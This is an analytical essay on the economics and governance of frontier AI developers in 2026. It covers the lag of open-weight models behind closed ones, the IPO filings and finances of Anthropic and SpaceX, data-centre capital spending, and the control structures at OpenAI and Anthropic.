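*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long developers of closed models stay ahead. For each open-weight model, Raschka identified the first public closed model to score at least as well on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different index, Epoch AI found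 that the lag had averaged four months since January.

A developer that spent $3 billion on a model and kept its lead for 93 days would have to earn about $32 million a day, after running costs, to recover the money in that time. Some customers would stay longer, but others don't need the best model at all. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on one index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla concludes, from tests of how long a task each type of model can handle, that either type is good enough for work that takes a person less than eight hours.

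The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) spent seven months investigating how American firms use Chinese models. Their main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these firms used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committee chairmen concluded that businesses of all sizes were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American ones.

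Investors in AGI hope to charge for work such as customer assistance. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen model to handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. It adds that House committees found neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. If so, Alibaba earned nothing from this work, and the gain went to Airbnb, its customers and the companies that supplied the computers.

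Developers have different reasons to give models away. Korinek and Vipra note that Meta earns its money from advertising, so it lost little by releasing its Llama models. Amazon rents out computers, and free models may bring it more customers. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, finds that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and that wide adoption helps them improve the models. By March, people had built more than 100,000 variants of Qwen.

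Some of this competition may not last. The House committees say Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and rely on state funds and subsidised computing. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. A company that has already downloaded a model can keep running it, but it might have to pay for the next one. The chairmen also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts and critical infrastructure, which would help American developers charge more. Their proposal to fund American open-weight models would have the opposite effect.

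### How a few developers could keep more

Korinek and Vipra doubt that fierce competition will continue, because the largest developer can spread the fixed cost of training over the most customers. Spending on computing to train leading models has roughly tripled each year, and they calculate that, as a result, a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers.

Suppose developers together earn $30 billion a year after running costs, and each must spend $10 billion a year on training to keep up. The market can support three of them. If the cost of training triples and the market doesn't grow, it can support only one, which would be free to raise its prices. Korinek and Vipra accept that the market is growing too, and are unsure whether it or training costs will grow faster. In many internet platform markets, companies competed for years at heavy losses before one or a few survivors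 started to earn monopoly profits.

A shortage of computing power could also keep prices high. If 1,000 firms each want a machine clerk but there are only enough chips to run 100, the developer can charge what the hundredth-highest bidder will pay, perhaps $40,000. A rival can't undercut this price without chips of its own. But the company that makes the chips can raise its prices too and take much of this profit. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024. Google, which designs its own chips, is better placed to keep the profit from a shortage than a developer that has to buy them.

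Customers may also be slow to change supplier, which Korinek and Vipra think makes a leading company's position much more secure. They point out that Google and Microsoft have built AI into the office software that many firms already use. An agent that has worked with a firm's files for two years may be as hard to replace as an experienced employee. For simpler uses, the firms that adopted Qwen show that switching is possible when the saving is large enough. Network effects, which helped the internet platforms, are much weaker here because one person's chatbot doesn't get much better when a friend joins.

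The most important possibility for AGI is what Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. A developer with the best AI can use it to do research faster, and so extend its lead. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its rival, and better internal models make its research 20% faster. In the next 12 months it will make as much progress as the rival would in 14.4, so its lead will grow to 5.4 months. The larger lead might then make its research even faster. If AI could eventually improve itself without human help, one developer might get so far ahead that nobody could sell a close substitute.

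Public models show little sign of this so far. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November 2026. But Raschka notes that laboratories may have had better models in private. Followers can also learn from a leader's product. The House committees cite federal findings that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and copy their abilities. A leader could prevent this by keeping its best model to itself, but it would then have to make money from the model without selling access to it.

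Governments might not tolerate a monopoly over most of the world's work. Korinek and Vipra discuss requiring developers to share research results, setting common standards so that customers can switch easily, and regulating AI as a public utility with equal access for similar customers. The case for such rules would grow stronger as one developer controlled more of the economy, so even a developer with no rivals might be unable to charge as much as its customers would pay.

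### From the wage bill to an investor's return

A developer's annual revenue is

revenue = wage bill × addressable share × price as a fraction of the wage × market share

and its profit is revenue times its profit margin. To keep the example simple, assume that employers hand over all the addressable work, that they want no more of it when it becomes cheaper, and that the margin is what remains after running costs, continuing research and tax.

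Investors have to pay for development before they know whether it will succeed. If success has a probability p and brings a profit of Π at the end of each year for n years, after a wait of T years, then the most they could rationally pay today is

V = p × Π × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r × (1 + r)^−T

where r is the discount rate, which is higher for riskier investments.

| | Low assumptions | High assumptions |
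|---|---|---|
| World wage bill | $62 trillion | $62 trillion |
| Addressable share | 10% | 40% |
| Price as a fraction of the wage | 10% | 30% |
| Developer's market share | 15% | 30% |
| **Revenue per year** | **$93 billion** | **$2.2 trillion** |
| Profit margin | 10% | 40% |
| **Profit per year** | **$9.3 billion** | **$893 billion** |
| Wait before profits start | 10 years | 5 years |
| Time that profits last | 10 years | 20 years |
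| Discount rate | 15% | 10% |
| **Value today if success were certain** | **$11.5 billion** | **$4.7 trillion** |
| Probability of success | 10% | 10% |
| **Most that investors could rationally pay** | **$1.2 billion** | **$472 billion** |

The high addressable share is close to the 38% of the wage bill that goes to jobs people could do from home. None of the high assumptions is absurd on its own, but together they make the investment worth about 400 times as much as the low assumptions do. Even under the high assumptions, revenue is less than 4% of the wage bill.

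A developer's profit on each dollar of wages it replaces is the price multiplied by the margin, which comes to 1 cent under the low assumptions and 12 cents under the high ones. Nordhaus's 2.2% falls between them, though he measured a share of society's gain rather than of wages. If the developer kept 2.2 cents per dollar and the other high assumptions held, its profit would be about $164 billion a year. A 10% chance of that would be worth $87 billion today. A low capture rate therefore greatly reduces the potential profit but still leaves an incentive to pursue it.

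An investor could justify spending a lot without thinking the high assumptions are likely. If a developer has a 10% chance of success, and a successful developer has a 10% chance of reaching the high case and otherwise ends up in the low one, the investment is worth about $48 billion. All but $1 billion of that comes from the 1% chance of reaching the high case.

This reasoning can justify almost any spending if the imagined prize is large enough, so the assumed probability needs support. If the chance were one in 10,000, the high case would be worth less than $500 million. Past improvements in AI make 1% easier to defend than one in 10,000, but nobody can measure the chance that a particular company will build AGI and then dominate the market for 20 years.

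The high assumptions also work against each other. A price of 30% of the wage would reduce the addressable share by making some work not worth automating, and would reduce the market share by attracting competitors. If competition drives the price down, more work becomes worth automating, but the margin shrinks.

Investors as a group can also make a mistake that each would avoid alone. If ten developers each expect a 30% market share, together they could raise up to $4.7 trillion under the high assumptions, even though at most three can be right about their share. The other seven might lose most of their investors' money, but that money would still have paid for attempts to build AGI.

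## What company accounts and share offerings show

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must publish a prospectus, which contains its accounts and describes its business and risks. Two AI developers filed one in 2026, SpaceX (the rocket company that now owns xAI) in May and Anthropic in October. We can use these filings to compare the market sizes that AI companies claim with what customers pay them.

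### The markets that companies claim

SpaceX told investors that it had identified "the largest actionable total addressable market in human history", worth $28.5 trillion a year outside China and Russia. Fortune (2026) gives the breakdown:

| Market | Claimed size per year |
|---|---|
| AI applications for businesses | $22.7 trillion |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion |
| AI subscriptions for consumers | $0.8 trillion |
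| Digital advertising | $0.6 trillion |
| Satellite broadband and mobile connections | $1.6 trillion |
| Space | $0.4 trillion |

AI makes up 93% of the total, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026), and most of that is business applications. The technology analyst Ben Bajarin puts yearly spending on business software outside China at almost $1.5 trillion (quoted in Fried, *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). SpaceX's figure for business applications is 15 times as large, so it must include money that firms now spend on something other than software, presumably wages.

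Anthropic's figure is even larger, but the evidence for it is weaker. In August The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors its market was worth more than $30 trillion, according to *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'* (Nolan, 2026). SpaceX put its number in its own filing, whereas the Journal got Anthropic's from unnamed people two months before the company published a prospectus. The figure is therefore best treated as a press report of what Anthropic planned to say.

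The same people said that Anthropic had started from all the work that AI models could complete. This is Barnett and colleagues' method applied to part of the wage bill. At 2026 pay, the $30 trillion is about 45% of the world's $67 trillion wage bill, while jobs that people could do from home account for about $25 trillion. Anthropic would therefore have to count some work in other jobs too, such as the hours doctors spend on records.

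Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter, called the claim absurd because US GDP is only $32.5 trillion. This isn't a very good objection, since Anthropic sells worldwide and the world economy is about four times as large. A bigger problem is that AI might do the work for much less than people are paid for it now. At a tenth of the wages, the market would be worth $3 trillion, which is still more than technology companies take in today. *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026) puts last year's revenue at $2.4 trillion for the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares.

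Other companies have made similar claims, and the size of the claimed market has been a poor guide to how well they did. When Uber sold shares in 2019, it claimed a market of $6 trillion by putting a value on every mile that people travel by car or public transport. Its revenue in 2024 was $44 billion, less than 1% of that figure, but by then it was profitable. WeWork, which rented out office space, claimed a $3 trillion market in 2019. It later abandoned its share offering, and it went bankrupt in 2023.

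Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, accepts that the size of a company's market affects its value, but thinks founders, venture capitalists and bankers have turned the total addressable market (TAM) into a tool for gaming. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026), he also distinguishes pricing a company from valuing it. He expected investors to price Anthropic and OpenAI using fashionable measures such as annualised revenue, instead of working out what their businesses could earn.

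Alex Brunicki, a partner at the venture capital firm Backed VC, told Nolan that professional investors are likely to treat Anthropic's $30 trillion TAM as a kind of mission statement and make their own forecasts from the company's contracts and planned products. He thought that small investors were more likely to take the number literally. If he is right, the number matters less to the people who supply most of the money than its prominence suggests.

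### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *AI*, a newsletter article on the company's prospectus (Parekh, 2026). In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion. A week after filing the prospectus, Anthropic added its third-quarter results, which Rijo (2026) reports in detail in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

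| Anthropic in 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including research. The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and non-cash gifts to charity.

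The second-quarter profit was the first in the six quarters that the original prospectus covered, mainly because spending on computing fell relative to revenue. Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Over those 15 months, revenue grew about 31-fold while spending on computing grew about sixfold.

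Customers paid enough in at least one quarter to cover the company's research and running costs, which they must eventually do for the cycle of investment to continue.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, compared with 144% in the quarter before, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic attributed its operating loss mainly to two costs. It spent $5 billion on computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts. It also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

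Competition may also have had an effect. Anthropic said that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, but the same sales would have raised it by about $6 billion without the cuts and discounts.

The prospectus reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but little of it came from running the business. Anthropic had raised money by selling convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, and it has to record a loss when those shares rise in value. For example, if a lender pays $100 for a note that converts into ten shares, and the share price rises from $10 to $30, the note is worth $300 and the company records a loss of $200, even though it has paid out no money.

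Changes in the value of such notes cost Anthropic $72.4 billion on paper, and related agreements cost another $8.8 billion. Together these slightly exceed the net loss. They matter to the other shareholders because the noteholders get a larger share of the company than their money would buy at today's prices. But Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, and at the end of June the company still had $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had ever raised.

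OpenAI is in a weaker position than Anthropic. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue had almost tripled from a year earlier to $10 billion, but that it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It therefore spent about $2.09 per dollar of revenue, while Anthropic spent $1.03 in the same quarter, before any adjustments. The two companies sell similar products, so demand for AI doesn't guarantee every supplier a profit.

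OpenAI's growth has also become less certain. Fortune reported in December, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. According to Axios (October 2026), a widely reported figure of $70 billion in September included all the money that customers paid through partners. Anthropic counts its sales this way, so comparisons between the two companies overstate Anthropic's relative size.

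### What customers are buying

Parekh attributes Anthropic's growth to Claude Code, an agent that writes software, and Claude Cowork, an agent for other office work. So far, then, Anthropic is mostly selling help with work people do at a computer.

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that by the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from 950 a year earlier. About 250 had spent more than $10 million. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers as a group were spending about nine times what they had spent a year earlier, though large customers count for more in this figure.

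Anthropic's revenue also depends on a few buyers. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the five largest customers provided about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each. Nearly half the revenue comes through online marketplaces owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic.

Anthropic found that another 5% to 7% of revenue had come from customers who broke its rules. Some experts told Fried that much of this revenue probably came from distillation, or training a rival model on Claude's answers. If so, rivals may have paid Anthropic well over $1 billion for those answers.

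These sales are tiny compared with the markets that companies claim. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives a fair idea of how much the developers now earn in a year:

| | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI together |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue × 4 | $68 billion | $108 billion |
| Share of a $30 trillion market | 0.23% | 0.36% |
| Share of the $67 trillion wage bill | 0.10% | 0.16% |

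Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but in the third quarter less than 0.1% of those companies' total expenses went to Anthropic. At that rate, a company with annual expenses of $20 billion, including $5 billion in pay, would spend less than $20 million a year on Anthropic, or less than 0.4% of what it pays its staff.

An optimist could take this as evidence that Anthropic has plenty of room to grow, but it could also mean that AI isn't yet good enough to do most of the work these companies pay for. Tests such as the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's trials on its own staff's work support the second explanation so far, though scores are rising quickly.

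Revenue doesn't measure how much human work AI has replaced. If Anthropic charged a tenth of the wage for each job and every sale replaced a worker, its $68 billion in revenue would imply that workers had lost $680 billion a year in pay. The employment data show no loss close to that size. Even the missing jobs of young Americans come to only about $43 billion in pay. So customers are probably buying AI mostly to help their employees do more, or to do things they would not have paid a person to do.

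This supports the claim about motive more than the claim about size. In the earlier example of a developer's possible profits, the low assumptions gave revenue of $93 billion a year after a ten-year wait. Anthropic already has almost three quarters of that revenue without having built AGI. A developer evidently doesn't need to replace much of the world's workforce to have a very large business, though Anthropic has yet to prove it can make a steady profit.

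### Bills for future computing

Anthropic has promised to spend much more than it earns. Its original prospectus listed about $800 billion in agreements to buy or rent computing. A week later the total was $895.4 billion, which Rijo says covers about two decades. That total includes about $121 billion for Google's cloud services. Anthropic has also agreed to lease Google-designed chips through the chipmaker Broadcom for about $161 billion over five years.

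If computing continues to take 48 cents of every dollar of revenue, Anthropic will need almost $1.9 trillion of revenue to pay the $895 billion it has committed. That is $93 billion a year if spread evenly over 20 years, about 40% more than its current annual revenue. If most of the payments are due in the first ten years, it will need closer to $190 billion a year. Anthropic reportedly hopes to reach nearly $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, so its commitments are roughly in line with its plans, but they would be very hard to meet if growth stopped.

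Many of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use and could leave at any time, whereas Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing whether or not it uses it. Tully looked at seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic couldn't cancel $441 billion of that, or 70%. That is about six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Other contracts are more flexible. SpaceX has also agreed to rent computers to Anthropic, a competitor, for up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but Fried notes that either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. The deal lets SpaceX profit from demand for AI even if customers prefer Anthropic's models, but SpaceX could lose a major source of income within three months.

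### The companies that build the data centres

The largest sums come from companies that were already rich. Fortune reported in October 2026 that they planned the following capital spending, meaning spending on buildings, computers and other equipment that lasts for years:

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
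| Meta | Up to $145 billion |
| Total | Up to about $740 billion |

The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Their plans for 2026 amount to about 0.6% of world output, far below the 24% that the imaginary planner in Epoch AI's model would have invested in AI. But they are large enough to strain the companies' finances. The Next Web reported in October that the boom had left Alphabet and Meta with negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more on equipment than their operations brought in after other costs.

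To see what these companies need in return, suppose that everything they buy in 2026 lasts five years and that they want to earn 10% a year on it. They would need

$740 billion × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) = $195 billion

a year from that equipment, after paying for electricity and staff. This is nearly twice what Anthropic and OpenAI together take in, and the companies will have to buy more equipment in 2027. However, a lot of the money pays for things other than AGI. Amazon builds warehouses, Meta uses AI to choose advertisements, and all but Meta rent ordinary computing to other businesses. Buildings also last much longer than five years.

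Damodaran (2026) warns in *The AI Trade Deconstructed* against treating all these businesses as one bet on AI. He separates the companies that build data centres, the suppliers that sell them chips and electrical equipment, and the developers that lease the finished centres. All three gain if AI succeeds, but he expects their interests to diverge. For example, a shortage of computing raises a supplier's profits and a developer's costs, as Anthropic's third quarter showed.

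A chipmaker gets paid when it delivers the chips, so it can profit as long as its customers keep trying to build AGI, even if they never succeed and it never expected them to. The owner of a data centre needs a tenant that can pay the rent for years. Only the developers and their shareholders depend directly on selling AI for more than it costs, and they have the most to gain from replacing whole jobs. Capital spending is therefore good evidence that companies expect to profit from AI, but much weaker evidence that they expect AGI.

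### What investors paid for Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. This price was above the range the company had expected and valued it at $1.5 trillion, as Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports. Private investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and press reports in October had suggested a value of up to $2 trillion. Anthropic (2026) announced that the public had bought $93.5 billion of shares. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion.

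Investors bid Anthropic's shares above the expected range even though the technology-heavy NASDAQ index had fallen by almost 6% in a day two weeks earlier. That fall had led people to ask whether the enthusiasm for AI was over.

The price was 22 times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue and more than 40 times its revenue of roughly $35 billion over the previous 12 months. The first multiple is about the same as that of internet companies shortly before the dot-com crash. In October 1999, 199 of them were worth a total of $450 billion, or about 21 times their sales of $21 billion. Anthropic is a much healthier business than they were. Its operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was about 4 cents on each dollar of sales, whereas the internet companies were losing about 30 cents.

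Damodaran's own valuation of Anthropic, published before the listing, was $1.48 trillion. According to 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), a Chinese news report, he assumed that the company's revenue would approach $1 trillion in 2036 and that 27% to 28% of it would be operating profit. Revenue would have to grow by about 31% a year for ten years to reach that level from the third-quarter rate.

One trillion dollars is about 1.5% of today's wage bill, or 3% of the $30 trillion market that Anthropic reportedly claims. An investor could therefore accept a valuation of nearly $1.5 trillion without believing the market is that large, but would have to expect one company to earn about 40% as much as 191 American technology companies did last year.

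The estimate is also very uncertain. Damodaran's worst case for 2036 is revenue of $200 billion (growth of 11% a year), and his best is $1.5 trillion (36% a year). If the company's value rose in proportion to its revenue, it would be worth about $300 billion in the worst case and $2.2 trillion in the best. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, doubts that anyone can make such forecasts for a company whose main product is only a few years old. He argues that the assumptions usually matter much more than the mathematics, which seems right here.

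The return on buying Anthropic depends heavily on its revenue next year. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated a buyer's annual return over ten years at a price of $2 trillion. If revenue next year is $82 billion and then grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade, the buyer earns between 2.2% and 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% available from US government bonds. If revenue next year is $193 billion, the buyer earns between 11.4% and 13.9% a year. At a price of $1.5 trillion, returns in both cases would be almost three percentage points a year higher, so the lower-revenue case would roughly match or slightly beat the bonds.

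### Why people invest and why people build

Most buyers of Anthropic's shares probably hoped to make money. They got little say over the company, because its founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Some of the seven technology companies also sell to Anthropic, which gave them a further reason to buy. Google, for instance, may get some of its investment back as payments for computing.

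Investors' willingness to pay supports the prediction that companies will try to build AGI, because it gives those companies the money to do so. It doesn't show that the investors will get their money back. They could be right about the technology and still have paid too much, as in Nordhaus's dot-com example. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it expected its costs to rise and its losses to continue.

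The accounts give less evidence about why people build AI. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors have to balance this purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Such statements are easy to make, but this one appears in a document meant for people who want a profit, some of whom might prefer a company with no other purpose.

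Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He thinks Anthropic tried to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it played down both the danger of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the prospectus understates the founders' motives other than profit, whereas OpenAI's launch announcement, which was meant to attract researchers, may have overstated them.

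The $2 billion charge for matching donations is slightly better evidence, because the company gave up something of value. A company that cared only about profit would match donations only if doing so helped it recruit or keep staff, which it might. Existing shareholders also sold only about $2 billion of the $93.5 billion of shares in the offering. They may believe in the mission, expect the price to rise, or have been unable to sell, since companies that go public usually stop insiders from selling for several months.

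Anthropic's business plan makes it hard to separate the pursuit of profit from the pursuit of more capable AI. According to Mowshowitz, the core of the plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company told investors that rivals would beat it if it failed to do this. Rijo reports that the company added in its November amendment that its models might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Someone who wanted to build AGI out of curiosity could support this plan, and so could a shareholder interested only in the money.

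Anthropic's contracts may eventually matter more than its founders' reasons for building AI. If the founders decided next year that AI was good enough, or that building a better model was too dangerous, the company would still owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computers. It could use them to run its existing models, but free models would soon catch up, so Anthropic would probably need to keep improving its own to charge enough to pay for the computers.

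## Who owns and directs the systems

An ordinary share gives its owner part of a company's profit and a vote in electing the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Founders who sell most of their company to pay for research therefore normally give up control as well as profit. Several AI developers have tried to sell rights to profit while keeping control. Their success has depended on how badly they needed money at the time and on who could leave.

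### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that could take investment, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million and whose stake earned $5 billion would keep $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion.

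The cap on investors' returns would matter only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale, as it might if it built AGI. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would also rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of 100 times the original investment would become more than 600 times after ten years, a return few investments have ever achieved.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and much more later. In return it got a licence to OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI. The board could in theory cut off Microsoft, its largest investor, from its most valuable product by declaring it AGI. This explains why the two companies reportedly agreed on the "$100 billion definition", which defined AGI by the profits that OpenAI's systems could generate for its early investors. A loss-making company would have found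 it hard to meet that definition, however capable its models were.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety. The episode therefore tested whether the board could enforce an unpopular decision, but not whether it could stop a dangerous model.

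No investor could vote to overrule OpenAI's directors when they dismissed Altman. But more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which also supplied OpenAI's computers, offered to hire them. If the directors had refused to back down, they could have ended up controlling a company with hardly any staff. Many employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. They may also have admired Altman or objected to how little the board explained.

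The need for capital contributed to this by giving Microsoft a strong interest in who ran OpenAI and giving employees shares that were worth much more with Altman in charge. Staff at a charity that paid only salaries might still have revolted, but they would have had less to lose.

### OpenAI since 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, the legal form Anthropic also has, and removed the cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation would also get more shares if the company's value rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

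We can illustrate what the Foundation gave up by assuming that the old caps would have allowed investors and employees to receive up to $1 trillion in total, and ignoring the extra shares.

| Total profit OpenAI ever pays out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Foundation's part with 26% of shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
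| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI becomes an ordinary large company and much worse if OpenAI captures a sizeable part of the wage bill. Investors gained most in the second case, which is the one in the argument about the $60 trillion prize.

The restructuring also changed the contract with Microsoft. An independent panel, rather than the board alone, would have to verify any claim that OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and cover models built after AGI. These changes largely removed the risk that Microsoft would lose access because of how the nonprofit defined AGI. OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, so it still had a reason to want an early verdict.

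The Foundation kept more control than a 26% stake would normally give it. According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general lets the Foundation appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. Ordinarily, an internal group assesses the risks, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

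Many people sit on both boards, which makes the Foundation a less independent check than it seems. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement protects the charity better than earlier proposals did, but says of these directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board. Christiano joined in September 2026 and observes the commercial board without a vote.

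A law professor told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. This is a reasonable worry, because OpenAI has already replaced one set of promises when it needed investors.

### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance profit against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Musk offered so much more than Twitter seemed to be worth that its directors could hardly refuse, even if they thought he would run it badly. Directors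 of a public benefit corporation could have taken that concern into account.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation permits its directors to sacrifice profit more than it requires them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against other interests, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Many of Anthropic's investors could meet this test, but a clerk who lost a job to Claude could not sue under the duty. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the status might lead some investors to discount the shares, though investors still paid more than the company had expected.

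Anthropic's more unusual safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, according to an Anthropic statement cited in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The four trustees in October were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

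The Trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors. The Swiss magazine Bilanz reports in *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) that the Trust can also stop company decisions. But the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Trustees who objected to a release would therefore have to persuade their directors to act, or replace them. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the Trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, presumably to give the trustees time to do this.

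The Trust's four seats out of seven may not give it a majority in practice. In early October one of the four was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. According to loops, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. Until the Trust filled the seat, the shareholders' directors could therefore win any vote that divided the board this way.

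The prospectus set out five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Right to profit | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
| T | The Trust | No | Elects most directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
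| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The single Class F share separates profit from control almost completely. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, worth roughly $20 billion per founder at the offering price. Together, these shares make up 9% of the company. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but could give away 98% and keep their say over the controlling vote. Issuing more shares doesn't dilute that vote either, so Anthropic can raise as much money as investors will provide without its founders losing control.

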